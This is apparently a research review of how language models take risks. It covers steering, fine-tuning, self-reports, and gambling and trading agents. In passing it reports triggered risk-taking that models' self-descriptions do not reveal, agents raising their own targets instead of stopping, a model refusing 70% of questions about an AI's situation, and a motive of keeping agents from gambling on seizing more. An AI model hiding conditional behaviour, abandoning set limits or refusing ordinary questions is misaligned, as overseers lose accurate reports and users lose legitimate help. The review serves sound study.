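In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) built a direction from choices between gambles. Each gamble could pay $0, $50 or $100, with different probabilities. Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model, made 3,000 choices between two gambles. After each choice, the researchers kept the gamble it had chosen and replaced the other with a random new one.

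The method treats each gamble as having an attractiveness π. The probability of choosing a new gamble B over the current gamble A is then

π(B) / (π(A) + π(B))

If gamble B is three times as attractive to the model as gamble A, the model should choose B 75% of the time. Over a long series of choices, the model keeps more attractive gambles more often, so its choices show how attractive it finds each kind of gamble. Zhu and colleagues used regression to predict this attractiveness from the model's activations, then used the regression weights as a steering direction.

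They tested the direction on four choices, including an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000. Pushing Gemma one way along the direction made it choose the risky option more often, and pushing it the other way made it more cautious. A direction built by contrasting words such as "danger" and "gamble" with words such as "safety" and "certainty" had little effect. This agrees with Kocielnik's finding that directions built from a model's own choices work better for changing its choices than directions built from descriptions.

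The choice-based direction also changed Gemma's ratings of how risky 150 real-world activities were. When steered toward risk-seeking, Gemma completed a sentence about stealing a cable television connection by calling it a "slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts. Rating theft as less dangerous is different from saying that one is willing to steal, so this need not contradict Kocielnik's result that choice-based directions barely affect self-reports.

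Zhu and colleagues also steered choices and ratings at different layers. They picked the most effective layer for each, layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings, and the directions differ between layers. Attractiveness has the same problem as the ranking of card boards. Almost anyone would find a gamble with a better chance of $100 more attractive, so the direction may partly represent how good a bet is rather than a liking for risk.

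Directions built from descriptions can change choices if the descriptions are concrete enough. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of reasons for acting in specific situations, covering 20 patterns of behavior. Five patterns came from the DOSPERT domains, one was sensation seeking, and others included being disorganized and giving in to pressure. The team built a direction for each pattern by subtracting the activations for one set of reasons from those for the other.

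Without steering, the seven models chose the riskier or less controlled option in 21.3% of new scenarios across all 20 patterns. Steering raised this rate to 82.7% or lowered it to 9.6%. Steering directions built from first-person situations also worked when the model was advising a user or carrying out a task.

These effects are much larger than those of Kocielnik's trait-based directions. Liu and colleagues chose the layer and dose that worked best for each model, and their test scenarios resembled those used to build the directions. Choosing between two described actions also doesn't require working out a good number of cards. The results show that concrete reasons can produce effective directions for everyday choices, but they don't show that the same directions would work in a card game.

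Their study also shows that steering can produce the intended choice for the wrong reason. Llama-3.1-8B left bags of groceries unpacked when steered toward disorganization. It explained that this felt spontaneous and flexible when the steering direction was built from reasons, but wrote that it wasn't in the mood to unpack when the direction was built from final answers. On recreational risk, answer-based directions tended to make the model romanticize danger instead of accepting a calculated risk. A score based only on the final choice would not detect this difference.

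### Models trained on risky choices

Fine-tuning gives a more encouraging result for self-reports. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models to consistently choose either the risky or the safe option in many scenarios. For example, a model might learn to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller guaranteed one. The training examples did not label either option as risky or safe. When later asked to describe how they choose between lotteries, models trained on risky choices called themselves risk-seeking.

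Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-9B. They asked the model whether it preferred risk or safety, how they had trained it to choose between lotteries, and where it stood on a scale from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). All of the trained model's answers on the test set matched its training.

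This worked even with a very small change to the model. Instead of retraining all the parameters, the researchers added an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to a single layer. If *x* is the input to that layer and *W* is its original table of parameters, the output becomes

Wx + s(a · x)b

Here *a* and *b* are lists of numbers that the model learns, and *s* is a fixed scale. The product *a* · *x* is a single number, so the adapter can only add more or less of the direction *b*. Training the adapter is therefore close to learning a steering direction. When Bozoukov and colleagues replaced the adapter with a fixed direction, all the answers still reflected the training.

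Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found the same mechanism in Gemma 3 12B with a larger adapter, which could have learned many directions. They compared what the adapter added to the activations on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and found that the additions lay almost entirely along one line. In a model trained to choose safely, the words most closely associated with this direction included "cautious" and "lowering".

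They also trained a steering direction from scratch, using only examples of choices. This direction changed both the model's choices and its description of itself. Kocielnik's own-choice directions did not change both.

The training data may explain the difference. Kocielnik's team built each direction from one game, so anything that distinguished favorable boards from unfavorable ones could end up in it. Betley's training scenarios varied, and a general concept of risk is one of the few things that would explain the right choice in all of them. Betley's self-report questions were also closer to the training, since they asked directly about risk and lotteries, while Kocielnik's team used DOSPERT and the Big Five, which mostly ask about other things. Training a model on varied gambles and then giving it the card task and DOSPERT would show how far the agreement extends.

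A score of 100% also doesn't show that the model can accurately report how much risk it takes. Bozoukov and colleagues scored whether answers were in the right direction, not whether a rating of 80 went with riskier choices than a rating of 60. Training several models to take the risky option at different rates would test this.

### Training toward a chosen attitude

A developer may want a model to have a particular degree of caution rather than a general preference for risk. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang and colleagues compared three ways to produce it: prompts, worked examples in the context, and further training.

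All six models originally scored as average on the 13-item financial questionnaire, but prompts easily changed answers to it. Higher scores mean more risk tolerance, and the lowest possible score is 13.

| Model | Cautious prompt | Neutral prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base version | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 |
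| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 |

The instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to follow requests, changed the most, so part of the change may be obedience.

Wang and colleagues produced training answers by using a target utility function to choose between gambles. Suppose the function is the square root of the payoff, and the options are $40 for certain or an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble is worth $50 on average, but its expected utility is 0.5 × √100 = 5, while the sure amount has a utility of √40 ≈ 6.3. The correct training answer is therefore the sure amount. The researchers trained models either to imitate such answers or to give them a higher probability than the alternatives.

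Training produced the most stable and effective changes. Prompts shifted the models in the right direction but gave little control over how far, and the effects of worked examples were unstable. Training is therefore the better option for a developer who needs a specific trade-off between risk and return.

Some of the models had no clear trade-off to begin with. Wang and colleagues fitted many utility functions to each model's choices and used the best one to predict further choices. The predictions were right 94% of the time for the instruction-tuned Llama but only 60% for a reasoning model built on Llama. Guessing would be right about half the time. If a model's choices don't follow a consistent risk attitude, its questionnaire answers can't accurately describe one. Training could therefore improve agreement between the answers and the choices just by making the choices more consistent,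 even if the model gets no better at describing itself.

### A link or a shared description

When a model trained on risky choices calls itself risk-seeking, it may have some access to its own tendencies. Or training may have strengthened a general idea of riskiness that separately influences its choices and its self-description. Its choices and self-description would agree in either case, but a model without access to its own tendencies couldn't report a change that affected only its choices.

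Wang, Engels and colleagues favor the simpler explanation, which is that the model already represents concepts such as risk, and training finds a direction that pushes it toward one of them. This would change any part of the model that uses the concept. If this is right, the trained model might also describe other people as more risk-seeking, which researchers could test by asking it about a stranger.

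*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the same findings differently, arguing that the models must be using privileged access to their own internals, since they describe a tendency that no one has described to them. It also cites an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices. This result is harder to explain by a general concept, because no familiar word describes an arbitrary set of weights.

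Other evidence suggests that any such access is limited. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), when the researcher Lindsey added directions for particular concepts to a model's activations, the model reported them about 20% of the time, with no false reports in control runs. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the directions for describing risky choices and for describing insecure code were nearly orthogonal. With the code direction, models gave the trained answer to questions about risk only about 10% of the time, so they did not seem to have acquired a general ability to describe themselves.

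In the most useful test, Wang, Engels and colleagues trained Gemma to choose riskily when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safely otherwise. The trained model did this almost perfectly on new examples, but it did worse than the original model on questions that should have revealed the trigger's influence. Betley's team had reported better results on this test, so this part of their work did not replicate in Gemma.

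A general idea of riskiness would explain both results with Gemma. A model that always takes risks could describe itself correctly using only this idea, but the idea contains no information about when a model takes risks. This explanation therefore seems more likely than detailed self-knowledge for risk attitudes, though the experiment with random weights suggests that it may not cover every kind of self-report. A developer who fine-tunes a model on varied risky choices can expect its self-description to change in the same direction. The self-description is much less likely to reveal that the model takes risks only under certain conditions, such as when it controls a large budget.

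## Risk-taking by agents in open tasks

A developer who gives a model a budget wants to know how it will act over a long job in which nobody states the odds. Kocielnik and colleagues give financial advice as an example, since an auditor would want the model's stated risk attitude to indicate how it will act. An open task of this kind differs from a described gamble in four ways:

- It takes many steps, and the agent sees the result of each one before choosing the next.
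- The agent sets some of its own goals, such as how much to win before stopping.
- Nobody tells the agent the odds, so it has to estimate them.
- Consequences carry over, so an agent that loses half its money today has half as much to bet tomorrow.

Each of these features makes behavior harder to interpret. An agent can lose everything because it is risk-seeking, overestimates its chances, does not stop, or has a bug in its code. Few experiments have all four features, and most measure only behavior in the open task, without testing whether a questionnaire or a set of gambles predicts it.

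### A slot machine that loses money

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six small or older models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.1-8B, play a slot machine. The machine had a 30% chance of paying three times the bet, so each bet lost 10% on average. Models started each game with $100 and played until they stopped or went bankrupt.

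The researchers tested all 32 combinations of five optional instructions. One told the model to set its own goal, another told it to maximize its final balance, and another gave the odds. Models played under each combination with a fixed bet of $10 and with bets they chose between $5 and $100. Each model played 50 games in each of the resulting 64 conditions.

With fixed bets, each model went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of its games. When models could choose how much to bet, the range was 5% to 72%. LLaMA's bankruptcy rate rose from 0.4% to 72.3%.

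Part of this gap comes from the size of the bets. A $10 bet loses $1 on average, so a player who never stopped would last 100 rounds on average. To control for bet size, Lee and colleagues retested three of the models with the same maximum bet for both groups, set at values from $10 to $70. One group had to bet the maximum every round, and the other could bet less. The group that could bet less still went bankrupt more often at every maximum, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

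A further experiment with LLaMA suggests why:

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2% |
| Model picks one stake up to $70 and keeps it | 5% |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger lies in choosing again after a loss, when a gambler may try to win the money back. After one loss, models that could choose their bet size increased the share of their balance that they bet by an average of 58%. With a fixed $10 bet, that share rises by about 10%, only because the balance shrinks.

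Arithmetic may explain some of the results in the table, though. A player who loses $70 out of $100 has $30 left, which doesn't cover another $70 bet, while a player who can lower the stake can keep betting. In a repeat of the comparison, LLaMA also placed no bet in 44 of 100 games with a fixed stake. The 85% therefore reflects how willing the model was to start and keep betting, as well as how boldly it bet.

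#### Goals that move

Lee and colleagues studied the effect of goals in a separate investment task, in which models could leave safely or choose among three gambles that all lost money on average. Telling models to set their own goal raised bankruptcies from about 19% of games to about 36%. Telling them to maximize their reward had no clear effect.

Models with a goal also chose the most variable gamble more often, in 38% to 42% of choices compared with 26% to 32% for models without one, although it had the same expected loss as the least variable gamble. An agent with a target may take large risks without preferring risk, because large bets can improve its chance of reaching the target. On the slot machine, a player who wants to turn $100 into $200 succeeds about 45% of the time with a few large bets but only about 26% of the time with $10 bets, because each extra round loses money on average.

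This doesn't explain why the models kept raising their targets. When only explicitly stated goals are counted, the models raised their targets in 25% to 37% of games with the goal instruction and in almost none without it. Developers therefore can't rely on an agent to stop when it reaches its own target.

The experiments included neither a risk questionnaire nor a separate test with one-off gambles, so they can't show whether either would have identified LLaMA as the model most likely to go bankrupt. They do provide some evidence of a common tendency across several games. The researchers built steering directions from Gemma-2-9B's bets in three gambling games and tested them across those games. Seven of ten combinations changed the betting as predicted, one short of the eight the team had set in advance as the pass mark.

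### Poker and a season of football bets

*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a game in which other players affect the outcome. Six models played no-limit Texas Hold'em at six-seat tables, in 30 sessions of 100 hands. The researchers recorded how often each model chose to put chips in before the first shared cards appeared, and how often it raised at that stage.

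At poker tables with six copies of the same model, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands and raised in about 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered only 18% to 23%. When the six different models played one another, four kept roughly the same style, while GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini, already the most cautious, became even more cautious.

Most models also entered fewer hands when the forced bets rose from 10 chips to 200, or when they alone started with fewer chips. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising, and Gemini barely changed.

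These styles are stable, but a poker style reflects both risk attitude and skill. Entering many hands can be good play against timid opponents. GPT-5.4 won 31% of hands at the mixed tables and Gemini won 8%, though these figures leave out the chips each model lost on other hands. The prompt also didn't tell the models what to aim for.

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) uses a task closer to real work. Agents started with £100,000 and bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. They had to build their own prediction models from historical data, find bets with favorable odds and choose each stake, typically using 500 to 1,000 tool calls per season.

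The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, which gives the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. If a bet wins with probability *p* and pays *b* pounds of profit per pound staked, the best share of one's money to stake is

(bp − (1 − p)) / b

For an even-money bet with a 55% chance of winning, betting 10% of wealth maximizes growth. Maximizing growth means maximizing the average logarithm of wealth, which is the *r* = 1 case of the utility function for gambles. The task therefore prescribes a fairly cautious attitude to risk, and an agent that follows the instructions reveals little about its own attitude.

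Five models played five seasons each. Every model lost money on average, from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5, and six of the 25 runs ended with nothing. Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to predictions that were worse than the bookmakers', and say that poor control of stakes made the losses larger.

Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but in seven runs the agent wrote code for it and never used it. One Kimi run had a correct formula but accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match. The agent had failed to carry out its plan, which a questionnaire about risk attitude would not have predicted.

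GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in both studies, and their positions reversed between poker and football betting. GPT-5.4 was the boldest poker player but placed the fewest football bets, an average of 115 a season, and never went broke. In one run it cut its stakes to pennies after concluding that it couldn't beat the bookmakers. Gemini was the most cautious poker player but placed the most football bets, an average of 360 a season, and went broke in at least one season. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and differences in forecasting skill could explain the reversal.

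### Drones, patients and portfolios

Comparing open tasks directly requires some way to separate attitude from belief. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* does this by asking for both a danger rating and a decision. Six models and 100 people did three tasks:

- They flew a drone across a grid in a hidden wind, either correcting for drift or pressing on towards the goal.
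- They watched a patient's changing vital signs and assigned an urgency level.
- They divided a portfolio among assets with low, medium and high volatility.

In each task, the player rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted decisions into five levels, from most cautious to boldest, and fitted a curve that predicts the decision from the danger rating. The player's risk attitude is the average height of the curve over all possible ratings. A model that still acts boldly when it rates the danger at 80 scores as bolder than one that turns cautious at 40.

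The six models ranked in the same order of risk-taking in the triage and investment tasks. The drone task's rank correlation with each of these was only 0.33, because Grok 4 took the most risk in the drone task and the least in the other two. The other five models ranked in the same order in all three tasks.

Leaving out Grok 4, the one model that doesn't fit, is unlikely to explain the agreement among the others, even though dropping an outlier makes any result look better. If the rankings were random, the chance that dropping one of the six models would leave perfect agreement across three tasks would be at most 6 × (1/120)², or about 1 in 2,400. Grok 4 was also the least consistent model in turning similar danger ratings into decisions, which is a separate reason to treat its results with caution.

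The danger ratings raise a more serious doubt, because a model that habitually gives higher ratings will seem to accept more danger, and so score as bolder in every task, than a model that takes identical actions. Meyer and colleagues found that habits of this kind account for most of the differences between models on questionnaires. Comparing the models' raw actions in identical situations would show how much of the ranking shared across tasks remains without the ratings.

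If the order holds, these results are the best evidence that models carry a risk attitude from one open task to another. The players didn't fill in a questionnaire about themselves or choose between gambles with stated odds, so the results don't connect that attitude to either of these easier measures.

### Gambles with a story

Mikaelson and colleagues test a link to gamble choices. They wrote 13 realistic scenarios, six about human affairs such as medicine and farming, and seven about an AI's own situation, such as its computing power or autonomy. Each scenario offers a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of a better or worse one, so these are gambles described as stories rather than open tasks.

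Most of the models were close to risk-neutral in almost every scenario. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13 scenarios, giving up more than 20% of the expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only when managing a teachers' pension fund. In one version of that scenario, the choice is between a guaranteed return of 5.5% a year and an even chance of 12% or 2%, which averages 7%.

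To measure the effect of the story, the researchers first tested each model on purely numerical gambles of several sizes and spreads, then used the results to predict its answers in the scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5's answers did not differ noticeably from the predictions in any scenario. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, they differed noticeably only in the pension fund scenario. Models that mostly calculate expected value would behave this way.

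Opus 5 was more cautious in nine of the 13 scenarios than its answers to purely numerical questions predicted. A lottery test would therefore have predicted the behavior of the other four models well, but that of Opus 5 poorly.

Opus 5's answers may not all reflect an attitude to risk. In the autonomy scenario, it chose a guaranteed 14 decisions in every 100 without human review over a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. It explained that it doesn't value independent decisions for their own sake. If that is accurate, it gave up nothing it wanted and would have made the same choice without uncertainty. In that case, the choice doesn't show a risk premium, which only makes sense when the agent wants more of what is on offer.

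Opus 5.5 refused 70% of the questions about an AI's situation and 33% of those about human affairs. On the autonomy question, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when it described the sure option first. An agent working on an open task can't refuse every uncertain choice, because waiting also has consequences.

Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that answers to lottery questions may not predict how models act as agents. They leave it to future work to test whether their profiles predict behavior such as breaking safety rules.

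### When choices in a test don't carry over

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) gives some reason for concern, though it studies a different kind of preference. The researchers gave three open-weight models 15 choice tests, such as dividing money with someone else or paying to reduce pollution. Ten were established, and the researchers designed the other five. The same models then played three games of up to five rounds, in which they could contribute to a common good, help avert a shared loss or draw on a limited resource.

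The researchers described the choices in both the tests and the games with one formula, which weighs a player's own money, the partner's money, inequality and the environment. In the tests, all three models gave about equal weight to their own money and the partner's. In the games, they gave almost no weight to the partner's money and less weight to the environment than in the tests.

Because of these differences, when Abels and colleagues predicted the final round of each game from the test answers alone, they underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves, in every game and for every model. Parameters fitted to one game partly predicted behavior in the others. For these preferences, behavior in one strategic game therefore predicted behavior in other games better than a set of isolated choices did.

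The finding may not extend to risk. The formula treats each extra token as equally valuable, so it cannot represent risk aversion. A model that contributes because it is averse to the risk of disaster could appear to care about its partner or the environment. The same design would work for risk if the formula included a curved utility function.

### Trading agents with assigned risk profiles

Financial simulations usually assign each agent a risk profile instead of measuring one. This approach tests whether agents behave according to their assigned profile, and the results are mixed.

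In *AlphaAgents* (2025), an agent recommended selling a company's shares under a risk-averse profile and buying them under a risk-neutral one. A risk-seeking profile gave nearly the same results as the neutral one, so the researchers dropped it. *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026) compared risk-neutral and risk-averse versions of agents that manage a portfolio of funds. Annual returns differed by at most 0.15 percentage points, and one agent earned slightly more under the risk-averse profile. The ratio of return to risk also barely changed.

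An agent's label can also be a poor guide to how it behaves. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), one trading system had a generally aggressive design but held its positions on most days. The researchers suggest its behavior depended on the language model inside it.

When a profile does change an agent's trading, it may be because the profile contains trading instructions. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026) describes a market simulation that converts a numerical risk aversion into one of five descriptions. In the boldest, the agent is willing to make large changes to its position, and in the most cautious, it mostly observes or trades small lots. An agent that trades small lots after being given the cautious description is following the text, so its trades are little evidence of what it would do in a situation the text doesn't cover.

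The effect of a persona on risk-taking also depends on the kind of description it uses. Okada and colleagues used their foraging game to compare personas that state an intention about risk with personas built from Big Five traits. On their fitted scale of risk preference, the intention personas ranged from 0 to 1.35 and the Big Five personas from 0.07 to 0.92. The Big Five personas also changed how the agents learned from experience, which made them a less precise way to set risk attitudes.

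In an auction experiment, agents overdid an assigned risk profile by letting it change bids that an attitude to risk should not affect. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, the best plan is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, whatever your attitude to risk, because your own bid never sets the price you pay. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) gave models a risk attitude through an example, such as being willing to pay $5 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. Without such an instruction, bids were 2.67 too low on average. With a risk-averse instruction they were 4.71 too low, and with a risk-seeking one Claude's bids were 8.40 too high.

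None of this shows whether an agent's own answers predict its trades. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) gave three models an investor questionnaire but didn't have them trade. GPT came out as moderately aggressive, Gemini as moderate and Llama as more conservative. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), ten GPT-5.2 agents traded, five with high and five with medium risk tolerance, but the experimenter assigned these levels without a questionnaire.

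### All three measures in the same models

No published study appears to have given the same models a risk questionnaire, a set of described gambles and a long open task, and then correlated the results. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They want AI agents to be risk-averse because a risk-averse agent might accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on seizing much more.

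They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open-weight models to behave as if the description were always in their context. The target was a utility function with a constant α = 0.01 per dollar:

u(x) = −e^(−αx)

For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the average of e^(−0.01x) is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 ≈ 0.684. The certainty equivalent is then −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. The trained model should take a sure $40 over this gamble but refuse a sure $30.

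The training used open-ended situations, not menus of gambles with numerical odds. Dhoot and colleagues then tested the models on such menus, on questions about their attitude to risk, and on versions of the decisions that required them to call a tool or divide a budget freely. In the three models that learned the character best, stated risk aversion rose along with cautious choices.

The character also carried over to new formats in some models. When the researchers changed the format, the best trained versions of the two Qwen models chose the target option in 90% and 95% of cases. Versions trained directly on gamble menus chose it in 46% to 57% of cases, and when there was no menu, they often put the whole budget on the gamble. But on the two Gemma models, training on menus worked as well or better.

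This is encouraging for developers who want to set an attitude, but it doesn't settle whether a questionnaire can detect one. The description contains the words "I am risk-averse", so the same text could produce the stated attitude and the choices separately. The tool calls and budget divisions are also single decisions, with no losses carried forward. The table shows what each study can and can't connect to behavior:

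| Study | Behavior | Link to questionnaires | Link to gamble choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | slot machine, repeated investments | not tested | not tested |
| Rong and colleagues | poker | not tested | not tested |
| Grady and colleagues | a season of football bets | not tested | not tested |
| *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* | drone, triage, portfolio | not tested | not tested |
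| Mikaelson and colleagues | realistic scenarios with stated odds | not tested | tested |
| Abels and colleagues | strategic games | not tested | tested, but not for risk |
| Dhoot and colleagues | tool calls, budget divisions | both measured, no correlation reported | both measured, no correlation reported |

Dhoot and colleagues trained 12 versions of each of their four models, so they could already calculate the missing correlations across 48 models. If these models were independent, there would be about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4. But they aren't fully independent, and all were trained toward the same α. A better set would include versions trained toward several values of α, as well as unrelated models not trained for this purpose.

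Each model would answer the questionnaire, choose between gambles and do the open task in separate sessions, so that its earlier answers could not influence its later choices. The open task should run for many rounds with a budget that carries over, and the researchers should know the odds but the model should not. At each step, the options should have the same expected value and differ only in their spread. A model that forecasts badly would then lose no more on average than one that forecasts well, and the choices would reflect attitude more than skill.

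The model's beliefs would still matter, since it might choose the option with the wider spread of outcomes because it wrongly expects a higher average payoff. To measure these beliefs without disturbing the original run, researchers could copy the conversation at various points and ask only the copy to estimate the odds. They should score the share of money the model puts on the riskier options rather than its final wealth, which depends heavily on luck.

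The analysis should then predict the open-task choices of models that weren't used to fit it, using the questionnaire alone, the gambles alone and both together. If adding the questionnaire doesn't improve on the gambles, a developer can skip it. If neither predicts those choices better than a short trial run of the open task, the trial run is the test to use.
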